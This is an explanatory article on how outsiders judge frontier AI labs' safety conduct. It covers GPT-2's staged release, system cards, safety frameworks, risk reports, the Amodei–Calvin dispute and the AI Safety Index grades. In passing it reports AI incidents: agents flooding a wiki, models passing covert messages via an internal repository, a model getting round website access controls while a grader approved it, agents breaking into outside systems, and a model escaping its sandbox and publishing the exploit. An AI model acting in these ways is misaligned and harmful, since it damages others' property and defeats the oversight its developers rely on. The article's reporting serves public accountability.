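# Corporate responsibility in AI research and how outsiders judge a company's safety conduct

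## What responsible research involves, and what outsiders can see of it

Corporate responsibility in AI research concerns what companies owe the public while they build powerful AI systems, and how outsiders can tell whether they meet those obligations. Most of the debate is about frontier labs, the companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, with Chinese and European developers such as DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral close behind. Outside judges disagree sharply. In July 2026 a panel of seven experts, grading for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), ranked Anthropic first of nine companies on safety. In November a coalition of academics, campaigners and technologists signed *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which contains the sentence "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Both verdicts can be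 true, because a company can rank above its competitors and still be unsafe, and both depend on how much of a lab's work outsiders can see.

### From the choice of a project to the report of an accident

A lab can be careful at one stage of its research and careless at another. At the first stage, choosing what to study, a careful lab would ask whether a capability is worth having before spending money on it. It would also give its safety teams enough people and computing power to keep pace with the rest of the company. Outsiders see almost none of this. They can count papers and job advertisements, but they would learn more from how a company divides its computing power, which companies have a commercial reason to keep private. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that this information could alert competitors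 to a new training run well before release.

A responsible lab also has to contain its experiments. Many models now work as agents, running programs, browsing websites and using accounts to complete a task. A careful lab runs them in a sandbox (a sealed computing environment), cuts them off from the live internet and watches what they do. Outsiders mostly learn of a failure when the model affects somebody else's property. OpenAI's agents left roughly 17,000 posts on DSEwiki, a German software developers' wiki that had seen about 20 edits in the previous decade. Researchers led by the Nightingale Collective rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history and published their account in September 2026. A day later OpenAI acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In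 another case, which stayed inside the company, OpenAI's models used its internal software repository as a message board, passing requests and answers between training samples that were supposed to be separate. The public knows about this case only because OpenAI included it in a batch of disclosures, which Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026).

Rewarding a model for a behaviour during training makes that behaviour more likely, so a careful developer checks that it is not rewarding cheating. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) describes an OpenAI model that got round the access controls on a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. A second model, which graded the work, did not consistently treat this as a problem and marked some of the responses correct. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has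 argued that OpenAI's agents learned to cheat in roughly this way. Outsiders cannot inspect a company's graders, and developers now disclose fewer basic facts about training. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records that the average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers disclose, fell from 58 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps on training data and computing power.

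Testing is easier for outsiders to follow. A careful lab tries hard to draw out a model's dangerous abilities, since a model that fails at a task today may manage it later with better tools. It also lets others run their own tests. Companies publish many results, and users can repeat some of the tests on the released model, but they cannot see tests that the company ran and did not report. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reviewed 100 of the documents that developers publish with their models and found technical categories of information in more than 90% of them, while safety-critical categories often appeared in fewer than half. When a category is missing, readers cannot tell whether the developer never tested or tested and withheld the result.

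Internal deployment, the use of a model by the company's own staff and systems, often begins long before release. Because these models help to build their successors, a misaligned or hijacked one could distort safety research or poison the data that trains the next model. A careful company would put safeguards in place before staff start using the model, have people review the changes it makes and limit who has access. Outsiders see very little of this. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) observes that most legal duties begin only when a company releases a system to the public. Charnock and colleagues propose that companies disclose, among other things, how long their models run without human steering and what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews. They acknowledge that full publication could expose trade secrets or teach a misaligned model how to evade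 its safeguards, so they suggest public summaries, with the details going to regulators and trusted third parties. This arrangement can work where a company agrees to it. With Anthropic's permission, David Rein of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of the company's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

Release is the stage that everyone can see. Thousands of strangers try the model, attack its safeguards and publish what they find, so a company that releases a model with weak protections tends to hear about it quickly. Decisions about publishing research are harder to judge, because openness lets others check the work and prepare defences but also makes it available to people who would misuse it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this the transparency-security trade-off. The last stage is reporting accidents. A careful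 company would detect an accident quickly, warn the people it had harmed and publish enough for other labs to avoid the same mistake. Outsiders can see only what the company reports and any traces the accident leaves on other people's servers.

### GPT-2: a company withholds its research

The best-known early case of a lab holding back research on safety grounds is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. It had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, and could continue a prompt with several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company would publish a technical paper and a much smaller model, but would withhold the full model, the training data and the training code for fear that people would use them to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. OpenAI called the decision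 an experiment, said it was not sure the decision was right, and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to gain time for a discussion about when AI researchers should publish.

Many researchers saw OpenAI's decision to withhold the large GPT-2 model as a publicity stunt. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, described the reaction of AI academics as largely negative. The researcher Matt Gardner complained in a tweet that journalists had got an early look at the large model while no researcher that he knew of had seen it (reproduced in The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator*). Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, called the approach counterproductive, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI's controversial model is a potential threat*. Amanda Askell and Miles Brundage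 of OpenAI defended it, saying they were not highly confident that the good uses would outweigh the bad.

Hugh Zhang made a fuller case against withholding in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019). Zhang argued that restricting access is the only protection against an engineered virus, but that a faked photograph loses most of its power once people know how easy faking is, which is why society had come through thirty years of Photoshop. Zhang put GPT-2 in the same class as Photoshop and concluded that publicity would protect people better than secrecy. Secrecy also stopped other researchers from verifying a company's claims about its own model, Zhang wrote, and if OpenAI really was worried, it could commit to a release date. People who worked on AI policy were much warmer towards OpenAI's decision, according to *GPT-2 kickstarted the conversation about publication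 norms* from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. They liked the attempt to start a norm, even if this particular model was not especially risky.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, with larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* records that by August the company had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Teams at Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI had also adopted staged release by then. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replication and planned to publish it in defiance of OpenAI, but dropped the plan after talking to the company and others. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", although researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda. In a Cornell survey, readers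 gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already in circulation, so withholding the full model by then offered little protection.

None of this settles who was right. One would expect nine quiet months if the model was harmless, but also if the delay and the warnings did some good. The replications are better evidence, and they suggest that the full model stayed private partly because other people who could have published their own version chose not to. In February, though, the critics could not test the claim of danger, because the company that made it held the only full copy.

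Staged release did not become common. As The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* recounts, the industry settled on testing its models, adding safeguards and releasing them. Then in April 2026 Anthropic limited its Claude Mythos Preview model to selected partners for finding and fixing security flaws. Outsiders had more evidence this time. The model had found real flaws in widely used software, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years, and independent security researchers were already reporting a jump in what AI could do.

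### The documents outsiders read

For most of what happens before release, outsiders depend on four kinds of document, and the company writes all of them.

A system card is published with a model and reports its tests, risks and safeguards. These were earlier called "model cards", and OpenAI published one with the full GPT-2. Their contents vary widely. *AI Transparency Atlas* found the most extensive safety testing in OpenAI's card for GPT-5, while xAI's card for Grok 4.1 concentrated on refusals and resistance to attack. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that for open-weight models, which anyone can download, the safety section is often just a general warning that the model may produce harmful content, with no account of how the developer tested it or where it fails. Even a good card describes a model at one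 point in time. OpenAI has noted that its cards "describe safety metrics at launch", as quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development*. Some cards also cover earlier versions of a model. Anthropic's 244-page card for Mythos Preview disclosed that an earlier version had escaped a sandbox during internal use and posted details of its exploit on public websites.

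A safety framework is a company's written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to satisfy laws in California and the European Union, sorts capabilities into tiers. A model reaches the middle tier for biological and chemical weapons, for example, if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. But it ultimately decides whether a model has crossed a threshold by "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", so a reader cannot predict from the text how OpenAI would treat a borderline model. The policy applies to externally deployed models and only "in some cases" to internal ones. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud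 and DeepSeek had published no framework when the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence in June 2026.

A risk report is a periodic argument, with evidence, about how much danger a company's current models pose. Anthropic published its first in February 2026 and expects to produce one every three to six months. The second ran to 186 pages and disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier (an automated filter) relevant to chemical and biological risk. The company had not noticed the gap earlier, as the blog rud.is explains in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), and no outsider would have found it. In *Anthropic Risk Report: August 2026*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that his opinion of Anthropic had moderately improved, on the condition that "they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Readers of the public text cannot check that condition,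 though an outside reviewer can check a little more. When METR reviewed the February report's section on automated research, it had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

The public can learn what went wrong from a company's incident disclosures. OpenAI set up a page for them after its models broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, and it added a procedure in September. Any employee may flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases, generally those involving third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay the details. These complex cases are often the ones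 the public would most want to hear about. By mid-October the page listed 19 incidents, and Forlini notes that most dated from May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. The government website in the hospital case remained unnamed. Companies also decide what counts as an incident. OpenAI had classed the wiki posts as another instance of misalignment similar to those it had already shared, and Reuters reported that its leadership had known of them for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Outsiders keep their own list, the AI Incident Database, which recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 the year before. Its editors draw heavily on English-language news, so it includes little of what happens inside a lab.

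### Three questions inside one verdict

People who call a lab responsible or irresponsible may be judging whether it behaves better than its rivals, whether it keeps its own promises, or whether its conduct is adequate to the danger. Comparing companies requires the same evidence about each one, which is hard to get because system cards are uneven. Checking a promise requires its original wording and a record of what the company then did, and a vague promise is hard to break. Judging adequacy also requires a view of how dangerous the technology is, and experts disagree about that.

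A hypothetical lab, Harrow, has promised outside testers four weeks with every new model before release, but gives them three weeks with its latest one. Its two rivals have promised nothing and allow two days. Finding the model's most dangerous ability would take about three months. Harrow has done better than its rivals, but it has broken its promise and has not tested enough. If it had promised only two weeks, it would have kept its promise, but testers would still have missed the dangerous ability. With a much weaker model, three weeks might have been enough. A judge who counted only broken promises would rank both rivals above Harrow.

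The two verdicts on Anthropic differ in the same way. The panel placed it above eight other companies, but no company got better than a C- for existential safety, meaning its preparation for AI that could threaten humanity's survival. The November signatories accused Anthropic of weakening its pledges and of racing to build a technology it warns against. They did not claim that any rival behaves better. David Krueger of the University of Montreal sat on the panel and signed the statement. Panelists' individual grades are confidential, so outsiders cannot know how he graded Anthropic, but he could have ranked it first of the nine and signed without contradicting himself.

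## The view that a responsible company should compete at the frontier and accept the costs of caution

Anthropic's leaders warn that AI could do catastrophic harm, but they still build it. They argue that others would build it if they didn't, and that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry more careful. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy the "race to the top". To accept it, outsiders have to believe that the company would give up money for safety and that its rivals would then follow.

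### The argument

The argument starts from the premise that many companies and countries can build powerful AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build AI first and the world would lose great benefits in medicine and other fields. One company can still affect how others build the technology. Amodei rejects the idea that the odds of disaster are fixed, as in a roll of the dice. On this view, they depend on which safeguards developers install, how carefully they train their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong.

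A company at the frontier is supposed to be better able to study the most capable models, where the worst problems appear, and to have more influence over the law. In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive anyone to a significant degree. Doing safety research on them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On influence over the law, even CA23 (2026), in a long LessWrong critique titled *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, grants that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

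The leading company is also supposed to set norms. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and the public can supervise the industry better with detailed accounts of the risks. Amodei's most concrete example is recruitment. Amodei asks candidates who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few do, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

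Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback. A leading company can do more to raise others' standards, but its lead also speeds up the field. A footnote to the November essay adds that a company that is behind can still drive a race to the top, though less powerfully.

OpenAI made a version of the argument before Anthropic existed. In its 2018 Charter, it said that advocating for safety and good policy would not be enough, so it also had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities. It promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI later put more weight on gradual release, arguing that society adapts better when new models arrive one at a time than when a very powerful one arrives all at once.

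Google DeepMind's version of this view depends more on which countries lead. In February 2025 its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and Google's James Manyika wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership and that democracies should lead it. They were announcing revised Google AI principles that dropped a pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance. A company can therefore use the belief that the right people must lead to justify loosening a rule as well as tightening one.

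The leaders of these companies have since moved closer to agreement, at least in public. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably to Amodei's September call for a slower pace. Trent (2026) reports in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Hassabis agreed too.

### Calvin's list and Amodei's reply

In October 2026 a draft federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices reached the press. Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, defended it in a statement that *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces at length. On 19 October Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue (Constantin, 2026,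 *I take responsibility*). His larger question was what kind of company Anthropic had become, and he cited nine of its recent actions. Two days later Amodei answered on X with nine others. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out both lists.

Calvin's first four items were about speed:

1. Anthropic had set up a team to design its own chips.
2. It had made deals for $500 billion worth of computing power.
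3. Its model Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks.
4. It was spending massively on computing power to accelerate AI research inside the company.

Amodei called these ordinary business and noted that they came before the September call to slow down. That is a reasonable answer for the chips and the computing deals, which any large AI company needs, but a weaker one for the other two. They are steps towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, and Amodei warned in his September essay that companies should pursue this "very carefully, if at all". The timing explains why Anthropic had not yet changed course, but it does not show whether the company has done so since.

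The next two were about Anthropic's rules:

5. Version 3 of the RSP dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop.
6. Anthropic was the first company to write a second, weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility.

The last three were about how Anthropic deals with government and the public:

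7. It told Congress in a letter, and later walked this back, that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration and not as evidence of misaligned goals.
8. It commented "you can't do safety from second place" after the White House announced an accord on superintelligence.
9. It shared the draft bill, which would have overridden significant parts of state law and, in Calvin's view, made it very hard for the federal government to block a dangerous model.

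Amodei agreed that Anthropic could have handled these three better and took responsibility for them, but Mowshowitz reads him as also thinking a company should expect to make some mistakes. Amodei made no such concession about the company's speed or its safety framework.

Amodei's own list consisted of things that Anthropic had done in the same year at a commercial cost:

1. It helped to pass SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and argued for a stronger version.
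2. It put very strict biological safeguards on its models.
3. It delayed the general release of its Mythos-class models.
4. It published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a set of policy proposals.
5. It clashed with the US Department of War over how the military could use Claude.
6. It supported export controls.
7. It refused to sell to companies under Chinese control.
8. It published long risk reports and system cards.
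9. It committed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei wrote that these acts "far outweigh the list you've made". But the two lists mostly cover different subjects. Calvin's is mostly about how fast Anthropic is going and what could make it stop, while Amodei's is mostly about its products, customers and politics. Doing the things on one list doesn't prevent a company from doing those on the other, and Anthropic did all eighteen in one year.

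### What the sacrifices cost

Amodei's reply relies on what economists call costly signals, which are acts that are evidence of sincerity because an insincere company would not find them worthwhile. Michael Spence developed the idea in 1973 to explain why employers value education. A degree can be evidence of ability, even if it teaches nothing useful, provided that less able people find it harder to get. The signal depends on that difference in difficulty, so an expensive act is weak evidence of sincerity if an insincere company would have gained just as much from it.

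Suppose an outsider thinks a company is as likely to be insincere as sincere. If 80% of sincere companies would delay a dangerous model and only 20% of insincere ones would, a delay should raise the outsider's confidence in the company's sincerity from 50% to 80%. But if a delay also brings good publicity, so that 60% of insincere companies would also delay, confidence should rise only to about 57%. To judge each of Amodei's examples, an outsider therefore needs to know both what the company gave up and what an insincere company would have gained by doing the same.

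Of these examples, the delay of Mythos had the clearest commercial cost. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not release one generally until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, it gave access only to selected cyber-defence partners. Amodei estimated that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A cynical company would also have had reasons to wait. If customers had used the model to attack hospitals or banks, Anthropic would have faced lawsuits and possibly a ban. It may also have been short of computing power, since Amodei has said that the company planned for tenfold growth in a year and then saw its revenue more than triple in a single quarter. Anthropic's own staff used Mythos during the delay, so the company lost sales but still had the model's help with its research.

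Even so, four months is a long time to turn away customers for the sake of publicity, so the delay is probably some evidence of sincerity. It also gave defenders time to fix flaws before attackers had a comparable tool, though that time was limited. By October, Anthropic was reporting that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

The biology filters are better evidence because they can be compared with those of Anthropic's competitors. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict the filters are and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. Every AI company would suffer if its model helped someone make a biological weapon, so fear of disaster alone cannot explain why one company's filters are stricter than another's. Anthropic either takes the danger more seriously or expects to lose more from a scandal because safety is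 its brand. However, the filters do not show that Anthropic is good at building safeguards. A company can sincerely accept the drawbacks of a safeguard that turns out to be flawed, and Anthropic's August risk report disclosed the eleven-month gap in a classifier's coverage.

Anthropic's quarrel with the Department of War put an existing customer at risk. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was the first frontier lab to deploy its models on the government's classified networks, and that the department used Claude extensively. Two days later, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says ‘we are patriotic Americans’* (Ma, 2026) reported that Amodei would not give up the company's "red lines" in the dispute, which concerned mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A purely commercial company would rarely challenge its own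 government. But many of the researchers Anthropic wants to hire would dislike working on either, so giving way would have made hiring harder. *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* (Thompson, 2026) is less flattering. It argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively and even to challenge the government. If so, the quarrel is evidence that Anthropic's leaders believe what they say, but not that their judgement is good.

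Anthropic's support for export controls is the easiest item to explain by self-interest, since restricting China's supply of advanced chips holds back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. But OpenAI has the same competitors, and Mowshowitz notes that it is ceasing to support the controls. If two companies with similar interests take opposite positions, self-interest cannot be the whole explanation. Anthropic's refusal to sell to Chinese-controlled companies is a simpler case, because it gives up the revenue directly.

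Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic gave up a lot in the nine acts and does not think any of them was a "nefarious scheme". But he believes that other legitimate considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases, sometimes in ways the public cannot see, which makes it hard to infer motives from conduct. Amodei also chose the list, and outsiders have no matching list of occasions when Anthropic considered a sacrifice and decided against it. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives a partial view from inside. Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, left in the summer of 2026, and still believes that its leaders are altruistic, but gradually became disturbed by "how high the bar seemed to be" for any decision that risked letting Anthropic fall behind.

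Anthropic made another sacrifice on 30 November, when Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security, on top of dozens it had already moved. This time investors could react within hours, because the company was now publicly traded. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) notes that the company had completed the largest initial public offering on record less than two weeks earlier, raising $81 billion.

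Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose by roughly 7% when the market opened. One morning's trading is limited evidence, especially as there had been rumours all weekend that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in defeating encryption. The rise still shows a difficulty in the argument. If investors reward a delay, other companies have more reason to try one, but the delay becomes weaker evidence about Anthropic's motives, because caution is good evidence of sincerity only if it is expensive.

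### Whether rivals copy the careful company

The best evidence that caution spreads between companies is the history of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 and wanted such policies to be "exportable". OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and Meta and xAI produced theirs in early 2025. The documents differ in strength but share a basic design.

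The frameworks' shared design may reflect Anthropic's influence, but *Two Anthropics*, a 2026 blog post about the company, points out that shared regulatory pressure could also explain it. The dates fit both explanations. No law required a framework in 2023, but the British government had asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before its AI summit that November, and the evaluators who later became METR were already promoting policies of this kind. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and California and the European Union later passed laws on the subject. Anthropic probably gave the others a model to copy, while governments gave them a reason to hurry. Even so, one of the sixteen, the Chinese company now called Z.ai, still had no published framework in June 2026.

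Embedded evaluators, outside assessors with almost the same access as employees, spread much faster. Anthropic committed to them in September 2026 and OpenAI matched the offer, while the White House accord advocated similar steps for the whole industry. The short interval makes Anthropic's influence more plausible here than with the frameworks. But OpenAI also had its own reason to make the offer, because it needed to win back trust after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July.

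Another company can also start a race to the top, with Anthropic following. In November OpenAI published the perplexity losses of its models, a measure of how well they predict text, as a possible basis for an agreement on pace. Zarkesh writes that such figures are among the most closely guarded information at frontier labs and that OpenAI released them without any assurance that others would do the same. He calls this a "true olive branch", but allows that OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to work in its favour. Anthropic published its own figures on 4 December, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*.

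The recruitment story is harder to check, because the evidence for it is Amodei's own recollection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the mechanism but suggests that candidates who want to look like a good cultural fit may tell Anthropic they care about a practice whether or not they do, which would give its rivals a false impression of what matters to recruits. According to CA23, Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some of its competitors' safety practices, meaning they would have been worse without it. This opinion counts for somewhat more because it comes from a critic who considers Anthropic's overall strategy deeply flawed.

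Companies may also copy each other in weakening their commitments. In October 2024 Anthropic revised its RSP to say that it might lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own framework might depend on whether others did something similar. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the second in Calvin's list, may be another case, since it is also weak on internal models. Anyone who credits Anthropic with the spread of the frameworks should also give it some of the blame for the spread of the escape clauses, though in both cases imitation is only one explanation, because all these companies face the same competition and laws.

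A fair account would also include how much Anthropic has sped up the AI race. Zarkesh thinks it has done so significantly, by pushing the frontier itself and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to focus on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has also helped Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's models (distillation). Nobody has a good way to weigh these effects against better safety practices. Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for its sacrifices but finds its net impact hard to justify.

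### The best available, and still insufficient

Mowshowitz regards Anthropic as "the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment". Which of these judgments matters more depends on how hard it is to make AI safe. If that mainly takes competent people who care about the outcome, Anthropic could plausibly do it, though it has some operations to fix. If the problems go well beyond that, Mowshowitz thinks "things look rather grim for everyone", including careful companies.

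This also changes the value of leading. Anthropic is competing on safety while also racing to build superintelligence, and Mowshowitz argues that it draws its rivals into both races. This might be worthwhile if the leading safety standard were high enough to prevent a catastrophe. He considers it woefully inadequate, and he points to Amodei's own admission that a company can raise standards from second place. That admission is hard to reconcile with the comment in Calvin's eighth item that "you can't do safety from second place".

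In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026), Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the AI companies, does not claim to be sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology more safely than the competition. But Soares argues that anyone who does so also takes on a greater responsibility to change the circumstances they use to justify it. Amodei could reply that Anthropic is trying to, by campaigning for laws that would bind all its competitors. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic's own strategy is an obstacle to an agreement to slow down, which would require the companies to trust each other. Part of Anthropic's case for staying in front is that it does not trust anyone else to lead, and this gives it a reason to keep thinking badly of its rivals.

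The November announcement contains a small example of the gap between what Anthropic does and what its chief executive thinks is needed. Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days. A supporter of the race to the top would say that a longer wait makes sense only if every company has to observe it, since a company that waited alone would soon lose the lead that gives it influence. A critic would answer that the danger is no smaller when a company acts alone, and that 14 days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed.

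## Judging companies by scorecard

Amodei chose the nine acts on his own list, and anyone who weighs them has to guess at Anthropic's motives. People who judge companies by scorecard try to avoid both problems. A scorecard is a published rating of several companies against one list of criteria, written by someone outside those companies. A company gets credit for publishing its safety tests whether it does so from conviction or to win customers. On this view, responsibility means meeting published standards, and good intentions do not make up for missing them.

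### The case for a single standard

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also campaigns on AI risk, publishes the best-known scorecard, the AI Safety Index. The institute argues that competition may reward companies for putting profit ahead of safety. If everyone can see which companies take the fewest precautions, those companies lose some of their reputation, and their managers have a reason to do better.

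Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) add in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that comparing companies shows what is feasible. Once one company has published detailed danger thresholds or hired outside auditors, its rivals find it harder to claim that doing so is impractical. Companies can also use a detailed list of criteria to see what to fix, and repeated scoring lets outsiders notice when a company weakens a promise. The study comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in AI risk management and publishes its own ratings.

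Scoring companies this way predates today's AI industry. Since 2015, Ranking Digital Rights has scored telecommunications and technology companies on how well they respect users' rights. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cites research on the 2018 ranking, which found that the scores helped campaigners because they were easy to understand and newsworthy. In 2023, researchers at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence scored leading AI companies on 42 practices that the British government had recommended, and no company met more than 82% of them. The centre published its spreadsheet so that readers who disagreed could enter their own scores and see how the totals changed.

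### How the AI Safety Index reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute first chooses what to measure. The Summer 2026 edition of the Index, its fourth, has 37 indicators, 35 of them from the previous edition, in six domains:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers the tests that a company has actually run on its current flagship model.
- Current Harms (nine) covers the model's results on safety benchmarks, along with privacy, military use and serious incidents.
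- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the company's published safety framework.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities.
- Governance and Accountability (four) covers corporate structure and whistleblowing.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers openness, voluntary commitments and the company's position on regulation.

The institute chooses companies using Arena, a public ranking of AI models, and includes at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. This brought in Mistral for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten when the institute made its selection in April, but the institute kept it in the scorecard for one more edition.

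The institute's staff then collect evidence, in this case up to 3 June 2026. They read system cards, research papers, policies and news reports, and send each company a 35-question survey about matters that are hard to learn from public documents. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered this time. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not, although xAI had answered for every edition since the first. The staff also summarise Chinese regulation for the reviewers, because Chinese companies work under binding rules on matters that American companies often handle through voluntary promises.

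Seven outside experts in AI research and governance read this evidence and give each company a letter grade in each domain they know well. They grade against an absolute standard, so every company could fail. The institute sets no fixed weights within a domain, so one reviewer can give the most weight to outside testing and another to the company's own tests. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

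| Company | Overall | Score | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
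| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

These grades come from the Future of Life Institute's table. Two grades are different in the institute's text, where OpenAI gets a C+ overall and the best grade for Existential Safety is a C-.

Anthropic led in five domains and OpenAI led in Risk Assessment, where two reviewers thought it tested for the broadest range of dangers. The reviewers also found gaps in Risk Assessment that all nine companies shared. None had tested its flagship model in a human uplift trial, a controlled experiment that measures how much a model helps people do something harmful. xAI failed Current Harms after reports that people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of minors. In Existential Safety, the three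 leaders did better than the rest mainly because they publish relevant research and support outside researchers. The panel found that none of the three had an explicit safety strategy.

### The arithmetic of a C+

Each letter grade stands for a number. Anthropic's six domain grades stand for 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but the Index gives the company 2.66 because the institute calculates with exact scores and rounds them down to letters for the table. OpenAI's exact score for Risk Assessment was 2.54, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, which is closer to a B- (2.7) than to the C+ (2.3) in the table.

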